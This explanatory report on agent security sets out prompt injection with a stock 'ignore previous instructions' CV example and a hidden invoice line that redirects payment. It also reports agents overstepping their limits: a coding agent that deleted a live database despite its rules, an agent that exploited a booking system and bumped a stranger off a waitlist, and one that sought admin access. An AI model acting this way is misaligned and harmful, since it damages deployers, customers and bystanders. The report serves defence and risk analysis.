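# Securing AI agents in business use, and whether their failures could become a systemic risk

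## What is a deployed AI agent, and in what ways can it fail?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, with little human intervention. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some let them move money or run computer systems. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it may access. The *model provider* is the company that supplies the agent's AI model.

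Agent security is the effort to keep an AI agent from taking harmful actions, and to limit the damage when it does. Much of it is ordinary computer security, but it is harder because an agent decides its own steps, partly based on text written by strangers. A wider question is whether, if many firms rely on similar agents, a failure at one firm could spread to others, and whether it could spread far enough to hurt the economy.

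### The loop and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats the loop of planning, acting and observing as the defining feature of an agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars have loops too, but the agents that concern businesses now run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next.

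A deployed AI agent combines a model with other software. Ordinary software, often called the harness, runs a loop that turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. Other software connects the agent to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and to a memory that carries notes from one step or session to the next. To use most of these, the agent needs credentials, which are keys or tokens that prove to another system that it has permission.

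The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand give the example of a procurement agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance they published in May 2026. An organisation sets the agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contract files.

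Suppose a supplier emails this agent an invoice. The harness places the email in the model's input, alongside the deployer's standing instructions. The model produces a request to look up the matching purchase order. The harness sends that request to the finance system with the agent's credential, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The model may request the contract on the next pass and approve the payment on the one after that.

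Each action the model takes in the finance system passes through software and a credential, and a deployer can set limits at both points. Whatever the agent observes enters the same stream of text as its instructions.

An agent's *reach* is the most harm it could do with the access it holds. For the procurement agent, this includes every payment it could approve and every contract it could alter, even if its work rarely requires either.

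Few firms seem to run agents with that much freedom yet. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found commercial agents in most industries, mainly of two kinds. Some work inside the firm on code, research or scheduling, where a person or an automatic test can check the output. Others deal with customers under strict limits and have a narrow job, such as extracting data from submitted documents. Firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Because these findings come from conversations with selected companies, they are better evidence of which uses exist than of how common each one is.

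Reid and colleagues also found that many deployers buy their agents ready-made, through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents. A deployer may therefore have built neither the model nor the software around it, but still decides what the agent can access.

### Agents that text can hijack

In this report, an *incident* is an event in which an agent caused harm or acted without authority. Incidents start in one of three ways: someone hijacks the agent through the text it reads, someone compromises a component or steals a credential, or the agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

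An attacker hijacks an agent through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in what the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate does not need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

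In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and that the comparison is misleading. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, a web form passes an attacker's data to the database, which runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this permanently because a database handles commands and data differently, and they can force it to keep the two apart. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next piece, with no built-in division between them. Developers can label some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but neither method creates that division within the model. David C concludes that a complete fix for prompt injection may never come.

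A successful injection produces a bad answer from a chatbot but an action from an agent. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. A line of hidden text in a supplier's invoice might be enough to make the procurement agent start a payment.

Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with less authority induces a trusted program to misuse its access. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the original case in 1988, which involved a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the computing company Tymshare. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded usage there. Ordinary users had no such permission, but they could name a file to receive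 the compiler's debugging output. A user who named the billing file got the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it act with the authority of whoever made the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because an injected instruction can pass for one from the deployer. If that is right, the deployer gains more by limiting what the agent can do than by trying to make it impossible to fool.

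### Subverted components and stolen credentials

The Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario describes a different route of attack. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents in the firm come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had rated as a risk, gains everything the agent has access to, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the requests appear in the logs under the trusted agent's own name.

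The scenario is invented, but each step involves a familiar weakness. The agencies add that attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to those of genuine ones. Attackers can also steal an agent's keys, which is easier when a firm keeps the same keys for long periods or shares them among several agents. An attacker who has the keys can impersonate the agent without having to deceive the model.

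Here the attacker has broken into something, so established computer security methods apply, such as vetting suppliers, replacing keys and watching for intrusions. Prompt injection requires no break-in, but the categories overlap. A compromised tool can send text containing injected instructions back to the model. The agencies' procurement case is also an example of a confused deputy, since the attacker gets the payments through by sending the agent carefully worded requests.

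### Errors with no attacker

An agent can also do serious damage while pursuing the task it was given. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they force restarts. Engineers call it specification gaming when an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose.

The best-documented case so far happened at PocketOS, a small American company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a mismatched credential.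 It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the live customer database.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole Railway account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The agent sent its command through an older programming interface that deleted volumes at once, whereas Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion. The command also made the backups appear to be gone. Crane believed for a time that his newest usable copy was three months old, and rental firms found their recent reservations missing. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the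 data, apparently in full. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

Many headlines focused on a "confession" that the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked for its reasons will generate plausible ones after the event. The agent's permissions are more informative. Crane had put explicit safety rules in its configuration, but the agent did not follow them. The rules were only instructions to the model, and the token still gave it the access it needed to carry out the deletion. A narrower token or a delay before deletion would probably have limited the damage to a minor nuisance, whatever the model did.

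In a second, smaller case, Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI firm, had OpenClaw, an open-source agent popular with consumers, book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book several weeks further ahead than the gym's system was meant to allow, according to an ABC News report quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, which removed them from the list and moved Andrew up to third. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not.

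ABC News published the story on 10 August 2026, and a day later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited it as an example of specification gaming. Andrew had asked a question and had not approved the removal. From the gym's side, however, the agent acted like an intruder by finding a missing security check and exploiting the gap against another customer. "No attacker" describes the deployer's intentions, and the people affected may not notice any difference from an attack.

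Such errors make up a large share of the known cases. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, sorted 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the security company Cyera. They verified 344 as relevant to businesses and found no attacker in 188 of those, or 55%. They counted 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the arrival of coding agents that work unattended. Heavier press coverage could explain part of the rise.

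The count is rough because the categories that Halamish and Tokarev list add up to 218, not 188, some entries concern robotaxis, and deleted databases attract more publicity than quiet attacks do. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical firm should expect. Still, it shows that a deployer who prepares only for attackers will miss many failures. Deletions also continued after PocketOS. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a coding agent had removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

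### High-risk settings

A *high-risk setting* is one where a wrong action can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as payments, patient care or critical infrastructure. The Five Eyes agencies want agents kept to low-risk tasks for now. They ask deployers to grade each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. They say some actions, such as deleting critical records, need a person's approval first.

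Whether a setting is high-risk depends on what the agent can reach from it, including access that the deployer has forgotten about. At PocketOS, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment, which would ordinarily count as low-risk, but the access the token gave it made the work high-risk.

### Local, spreading and systemic failures

A *local failure* is limited to one deployer and the people its agent directly affects. A *spreading failure* disrupts the agents or systems of several firms. It may occur through *contagion*, where the failure passes from one firm to the next through a link between them, or through a *common shock*, where a single fault affects many firms at once because they share a component.

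PocketOS is a borderline case. The failure harmed other businesses, because rental companies lost access to their bookings. But the published accounts describe no further failure in the rental companies' own systems, so "local" fits better. The gym case was also local, although the person who lost a place had nothing to do with the agent.

People use "systemic" loosely. Crane used "systemic failures" for faults in how vendors build their products. The Five Eyes agencies use "systemic risks" for errors that cascade from one component to another inside a single agent system. Financial regulators mean something much larger. In a 2009 paper for the G20, the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk as the danger that damage to the financial system, or to part of it, will interrupt financial services in a way that could seriously hurt the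 real economy, meaning the production and trade of goods and services. The handbook entry *systemic risk* from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a shorter definition that also refers to the real economy.

Because agents also work outside finance, the definition has to be slightly broader. A *systemic* failure is a disruption wide enough to interrupt essential services, such as payments, electricity or hospital care, and to harm the wider economy. Whether a failure is systemic depends on these effects rather than on the number of firms involved. If attackers used a popular agent to copy customer records from 500 companies, the failure would be spreading and expensive, but it would not be systemic as long as the companies kept trading and essential services kept running. A failure at a single company could be systemic if that company cleared most of a country's payments.

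## How do businesses limit what an agent can do, and how many have done so?

A business can limit in advance the harm its agent could do by making a mistake or falling for a trick. The guiding rule is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Most of the controls that apply this rule are older than AI agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise firms to run them as part of ordinary computer security.

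### Listing the agents and sorting their actions

Limiting agents starts with a register, because a business cannot restrict an agent it does not know about. For each agent, the register lists a named owner, the systems the agent can enter and the credentials it holds. The Five Eyes agencies advise deployers to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. An agent that an employee sets up privately then cannot log in to anything.

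*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) recommends that an agent's owner be the team that can revoke its access, rather than the team that chose the product. For the procurement agent, the owner might be a manager in charge of the finance system. The entry should also list any other agents that rely on the agent's output.

A register takes clerical work and annoys staff who want to try new tools. It fails when it goes out of date, or when an agent uses an employee's own login, because the agent's actions then appear in the connected systems as the employee's.

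The deployer next sorts what each agent can do. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose ranking agents by how independently they act, how far their actions reach and whether anyone can undo them. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Since one agent can take both trivial and dangerous actions, it is useful to rank the actions separately too. For the procurement agent, the result might look like this (the amounts are invented):

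| Action | What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Little, unless the data leaves the firm | Agent acts alone |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Staff can correct it before it goes out | Agent acts alone |
| Pay a known supplier up to $5,000 | Money may be hard to recover, but the sum is small | Agent acts alone, within a monthly total |
| Pay a larger invoice | Money may be hard to recover | A person approves |
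| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes to the wrong account | A person approves after phoning the supplier |
| Delete a contract or a log | The firm may lose the record for good | Agent has no permission |

Someone who knows the business has to go through every tool to produce such a table. The most likely mistake is to rate an action by its immediate effect. For example, changing bank details doesn't move money immediately, but it can divert more than any single payment.

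### Identity, credentials and permission

An agent should have its own account and keys, so that a stolen key exposes only that agent and the firm's records show which agent acted. Neelou and colleagues found that most coding, browser and office agents run under the user's login instead. If an attacker hijacks one of these agents, the records show its actions as the employee's.

Credentials should also expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and separate ones, issued on request, for the most powerful actions. This requires a service that issues credentials continuously, and if it failed, every agent that depends on it would stop.

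However, a short-lived token is still dangerous if it gives broad access. The agent at PocketOS deleted the customer database in nine seconds, so a token that lasted an hour would have been just as dangerous. Agents can also seek more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an employee there asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

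A permission that was right when granted can become outdated. In another invented scenario from the Five Eyes agencies, a firm's support agent keeps using access decisions that the firm made when the agent started up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the old decisions let the attacker use account-management functions. The remedy is for a central service to check every request against current policy.

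For the procurement agent, that service would check whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether the invoice matches a purchase order and whether the payment would push the month's total over its limit. Running totals matter because a limit on each payment does little if the agent can make hundreds of them. Halamish and Tokarev report that every case of financial harm in their collection involved an agent with no spending limit.

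These checks belong in the finance system. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, makes the general point in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent unable to delete production data will not delete it, however someone words its instructions.

Checking each call adds delay, and staff have to write the policy and deal with calls that are wrongly refused. The check also covers only whether the agent may take an action, not why it is taking it, so it would let the agent pay a fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier if the amount were within the limits.

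### Isolated execution

Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, with access only to chosen files and network addresses. This protects everything outside the sandbox from the agent's mistakes and any malicious code it runs. At PocketOS, a sandbox that excluded the file holding the access token would have prevented the agent from obtaining the token.

Neelou and colleagues estimate that a sandbox cuts an agent's remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and that a separate container or cloud machine cuts it by a factor of about six. These figures are ratios between scores in their own rating scheme, so they reflect their judgement of how much isolation matters, not measurements of money saved.

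The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability. That gives developers a reason to remove most of its restrictions or switch it off.

Isolation also offers less protection when an agent's job is to act on other systems. The procurement agent needs access to the finance system and email, and it could do its worst damage through those two permitted connections. Neelou and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting what leaves the sandbox and allowing traffic only to approved addresses. They also advise deployers to run an agent inside a disposable machine of their own rather than trust the sandbox that came with it, because attackers have found ways out of built-in sandboxes.

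### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions in advance can prevent irreversible harm. Halamish and Tokarev rank this control first. They counted 65 cases (69 in their chart) in which agents deleted data or destroyed code. In almost all of them, a coding agent could run commands with no confirmation step.

Approving an agent's actions uses up people's limited attention. The best published figures on this come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests. That alone does not prove they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

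Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

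Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and a finance manager responsible for the money might read more carefully. But real-world use of Claude Code also suggests fatigue. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

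Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that in 6.3% of those with manual approval, there was serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

However, when Claude asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must have been about taste or quality rather than safety, but they show that people do push back when a request is infrequent and gives them something to decide.

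A firm could apply this to the procurement agent by setting the threshold so that a manager sees perhaps 30 payments a month instead of 1,000. The threshold should apply to the total for each supplier, or the agent could stay below it by splitting an invoice. The Five Eyes agencies add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

The manager also needs to see evidence the agent did not select. Neelou and colleagues warn that in many business products the agent compiles the case for its own request. A manager who sees only the agent's summary could read it carefully and still approve a fraudulent payment. The finance system should display the original invoice, the purchase order and any recent change of bank details. Neelou and colleagues recommend that two people approve irreversible payments and changes to access rights.

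### Logs, revocation and staged release

Logs record what an agent did, which helps a firm notice misbehaviour, work out its extent and learn whose data or money it affected. They don't prevent misbehaviour by themselves. The agent must not be able to change them. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has write access across the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.

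The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Cragg adds that a firm should never treat an agent's own account of its work as the record. If the procurement agent reports that it paid 40 invoices, the firm should check that number against the finance system's log.

Agents produce long, repetitive records, which cost money to store and even more to read. Zack Korman, chief executive of the security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI did not catch its agents breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, even though it had all the logs. Korman judges a monitoring system by whether it would have caught such behaviour.

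Revocation means taking away an agent's access once something looks wrong. The deployer has to end the session and cancel the agent's keys on every system that accepts them. For the procurement agent, the firm must also hold payments that the agent has approved but the bank has not yet sent. These steps stop further harm and make stolen keys useless, but they also halt the agent's work, so someone must be ready to process invoices by hand.

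Revoking an agent's access can come too late or stop more agents than necessary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others acted autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which a manager may hesitate to do when only one of many agents is suspect.

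Staged release limits the damage from faults that a firm discovers only in use. The procurement agent might start by recommending payments for staff to make, then pay small invoices from known suppliers itself, and later pay larger ones. The Five Eyes agencies advise deployers to widen access in phases and cut it back after failures. During the rollout, the firm pays for both the agent and the people checking it.

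A trial without incidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe from rare failures. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of a harmful action each month, a three-month trial has a 99.4% chance of passing without one. The agent can also change after the trial, for example when the provider updates the model or an employee connects another tool. A firm that reviews permissions only at launch will miss both changes.

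### What a smaller reach is worth

Nagaraj and Lee offer a formula for comparing these controls. They adapt it from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount owed. For an agent it becomes:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose the procurement agent has a 0.2% chance of making a harmful payment in a given month, that the firm would recover nothing, and that the agent could pay out $5 million. The expected monthly loss is 0.002 × 1 × $5,000,000, or $10,000. If the firm caps the agent's total payments at $50,000 a month, the expected loss falls to $100. These figures are illustrative, but reducing the amount the agent can pay out by 99% reduces the expected loss by 99%, whatever the probability of a harmful payment. This is useful because past frequencies are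 a poor guide to that probability. Nagaraj and Lee note that harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods.

The probability depends on how much the agent does between checks. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A chance of one in 100,000 per step gives about 0.2% over 200 steps, and doubling the number of steps almost doubles it. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional, but their formula makes it slightly slower.)

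Nagaraj and Lee define severity as the size of the harm times (1 − recoverability). Recoverability is the chance of detecting the action in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once it is detected. If the damage can't be repaired, as when customer records leak and can't be made secret again, recoverability is zero however quickly the firm detects it.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of spending on detection or recovery can bring the risk of irreversible harm below a set limit. Only prevention can, by making the action impossible or less likely. Banks hold capital against bad loans because money can make up for the loss, but there is no equivalent reserve for leaked records. Detection still has a use that the theorem doesn't cover, since catching one bad payment may prevent the next.

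The theorem assumes, as the paper's abstract states, that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If a manager must approve a payment before it leaves, that assumption fails and review becomes a form of prevention. Its value then depends on how much the reviewer catches. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the expected loss in the example would fall from $10,000 to $8,640. At the automated check's 89%, it would fall to $1,100. These catch rates are for coding commands and may not apply to invoices, but the payment cap lowers the expected loss to $100 without relying on anyone to spot a bad payment.

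Multiplying three averages can understate the expected loss because the factors tend to rise together. An attacker who hijacks the procurement agent makes a harmful payment more likely, picks the largest sum available and tries to hide the traces. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

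### What firms have done

Evidence of what businesses actually do comes from reviews of agent products and surveys of the firms that use them. Security vendors paid for most of the surveys.

Staufer and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, for a total of 240 entries. They found no public information for 135 of them. Only nine agents had documented isolation. Of the 13 products aimed at business workflows, seven had options for setting up guardrails but no documented isolation or containment.

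The researchers read documents available up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. They invited developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A gap in the index may therefore mean that an agent lacks a control, or only that the researchers found no document describing it. The index also lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, a count that includes both actual harm and weaknesses that researchers found.

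Neelou and colleagues published their scores for 100 agents in June 2026 on the website of Adversa, a security company. Strong defences were found in 44% of the agents, made up of 11% that also had broad capabilities and 33% with narrower ones. The largest group, at 40%, combined broad capabilities with weak defences. Help Net Security's article about the study, *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, has a misleading title because the study had no pass mark.

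More worryingly, Neelou and colleagues report that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond, which is when detection is least useful. They also had no public evidence for 83% of the credit they gave for defences, so the scores may be too high for vendors that describe controls they have not proved. The study rated products and did not count incidents. Neelou told Help Net Security that the version a buyer deploys often differs in security from the vendor's default, so the scores cannot show how well any particular firm is protected.

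The largest survey of businesses that deploy agents is from ServiceNow, which sells agent-management software. ServiceNow and the research firm Phronesis Partners questioned more than 3,700 senior security and technology managers in 20 countries and published the results in October 2026. Of these managers, 57% said they had a full and accurate record of their agents in production, while 29% had found unregistered agents running. Two-thirds could not act automatically when an agent behaved abnormally, and only 44% built security into an agent's design from the start.

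These answers are probably too generous. In the same survey, 76% claimed to have a complete map of every agent's access, which is hard to believe when only 57% knew which agents they had. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 managers surveyed separately by the data-security company Rubrik claimed full visibility of their agents.

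ServiceNow's results for individual countries are similar. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports that 53% of British security teams had a full record and 24% had found unregistered agents. NDTV Profit's *92% Of Indian Companies Faced AI Agent Security Incident Last Year* reports that, of 500 security leaders ServiceNow surveyed in India, only 19% had made a single person responsible for agent security, and 30% had automatic checks that blocked an agent from going live until its security assessment was complete.

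ServiceNow's headline figure, that 90% of organisations had an agent security incident in the past year, is much less informative because its announcement does not define an incident. Economist Enterprise (2026), in a study supported by Rubrik, put the figure for "disruptive" incidents at 98%. TechInformed reports that Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 managers for the security vendor Cequence, and 65% said an agent had gone beyond its intended scope or authorised access. The 65% is made up of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who had caught the problem before it did material harm.

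A single survey could therefore put the share of firms with an incident at 29% or 65%, depending on whether near misses count. The surveys may also use different definitions of an agent. ServiceNow found that 35% of organisations ran more than 1,000 agents, while SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that nearly 40% of those in the Cequence survey ran more than 20.

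Cyera's collection of public reports defines its cases more clearly. Halamish and Tokarev describe their 188 cases without an attacker as ones in which an AI system directly harmed a company's production systems. They sorted the reports with an AI model and then reviewed them by hand. They believe five controls, including approval for irreversible actions and spending limits, would have prevented most of the business cases they verified. That is plausible for the deletions, but it is their interpretation of the reports, and Cyera sells data-security products. The collection also leaves out firms whose agents caused no reported trouble, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or how much good controls reduce failures.

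Banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators appear to have published almost nothing detailed about how they restrict their agents. The closest substitutes are accounts from software teams, usually published by a vendor. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automated check because tired engineers were bypassing permission requests entirely. The check has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

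Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer named Kai, who had built a tool that sent sensitive actions to a person for review over Slack. Engineers hated approving every step, but the company considered skipping approval too dangerous. Kai dropped the tool when an automated check became available and now often runs three or four agents at once. But Kai goes back to approving each action by hand when using an agent to review a colleague's code.

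## How well do defences against hijacking work?

Tight permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. Model providers and researchers also try to prevent hijacking. Prompt injection now succeeds far less often against the best models than it did in 2025, but nobody has eliminated it, and published success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

### Why the flaw persists

In remarks quoted by The Record, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, which has a proper fix called the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with blanks in it, which the database interprets, and then sends the values for the blanks separately. If a customer types a command into the "name" box of a web form, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

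A language model has no such first stage, which is why labels and training can only reduce the confusion between instructions and data.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) contrasts agents with conventional programs, where a programmer declares what each part may do and the system enforces those limits. An agent's planning has no comparable structure, so any input can influence any action, even without an attacker. In the paper's example, an agent extracts text from a PDF and mistakes a table heading for the name of a code repository. The agent then uses that heading instead of the destination the user chose.

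A blanket rule against obeying outside text would not work either, because agents often need to obey it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The agent can legitimately follow the recipe's instructions for that task, but they don't entitle the recipe's writer to the user's files. The procurement agent should probably comply when a supplier asks it to quote a new reference number, and refuse when the supplier asks it to skip the approval step. Telling these requests apart takes judgement, and an attacker can write text that exploits errors in it.

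### Training the model and filtering what passes through it

Providers train models to resist injection by showing them attacks and rewarding them for carrying on with the original task. OpenAI has automated much of this training with GPT-Red, an internal model that writes attacks, observes the response and tries again. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red and a group of defending models are trained together. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a failure, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their work.

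The second half of the defenders' reward is important, since a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained this way, failed six times less often on the company's hardest test of direct injection than its best model of four months earlier, with no loss of capability and no increase in needless refusals. (In direct injection the attacker writes to the model itself. The attacks that most concern deployers are indirect and arrive in emails, web pages or files.)

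Training protects agents best against attacks that resemble those the trainers found. Even thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated with small changes. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that screens text before the agent reads it or actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic's automated check on coding commands, for example, screens actions. A deployer can add a filter to a model it did not build, and the filter's maker can update it without retraining that model. But a filter will sometimes block legitimate work, and a well-written attack can manipulate one built on a language model.

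Test results vary widely with the model and the kind of agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts produced a breach 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A deployer therefore needs results for both the model and the kind of agent it plans to use.

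### One email through a plan-first design

Training and filters both depend on recognising an attack. A design defence arranges the software so that untrusted text cannot determine the agent's actions, even if the attack goes unrecognised. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed an influential early example, CaMeL, in 2025. *SPA* (2026) describes a more recent system that, like CaMeL, uses one model to plan and a separate, quarantined model to read untrusted material.

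Suppose a manager tells the procurement agent to pay this morning's invoice from a supplier if it matches the purchase order. The supplier's email contains a hidden line telling the agent to send the money to a different account. A design like SPA could handle the email as follows:

1. The planning model reads the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the order, compares the two amounts and pays the account on file.
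2. Ordinary software runs this program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number and an amount. It has no tools, so if the hidden line fools it, the most it can do is return false values.
4. The software retrieves the purchase order from the finance system and labels it trusted.
5. Before paying, the software checks the origin of each part of the payment. The account number must come from the finance system. The amount came from the email, so it must equal the amount on the order.
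6. The software makes the payment and reports it to the manager.

The hidden line in the email cannot add a step, because the planner finished the program before anything opened the email. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way. SPA also has the planner use only trusted input to record the purpose of each step and what its result should mean. Its labels track secrecy as well as trust, so software can stop private information from leaving through an untrusted route.

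False values can still do harm. An attacker who knows of a real order could send a convincing invoice for goods that never arrived, and the comparison in step 5 would pass. A human clerk could make the same mistake, and the usual remedy is to check the invoice against a delivery record. The design also assumes that the planner's input is trustworthy, but it isn't if the manager pastes a stranger's text into the request.

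The drawback is that the agent can no longer do tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next step. If the supplier writes that it has split the order into two deliveries and attached a second invoice, the program has no step for the second invoice, so the agent must stop or ask the manager to approve a new plan. A coding agent that traces an error message to its cause would hit this problem constantly, as would a research agent that chooses each web page based on the last one. David C pointed to one proposed solution whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

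How much a business loses by using these defences depends on how predictable its work is. A fixed plan suits matching invoices to orders, where staff can handle the exceptions themselves if there are, say, 50 in 1,000 invoices a month, but it suits open-ended programming badly. Labelling data as trusted or untrusted can also stop harmless work, because adding one untrusted search result to a trusted report makes everything derived from the combined text untrusted.

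### The Gray Swan competition

The largest published test of how well models resist injection by themselves is a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model providers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for prizes totalling $40,000.

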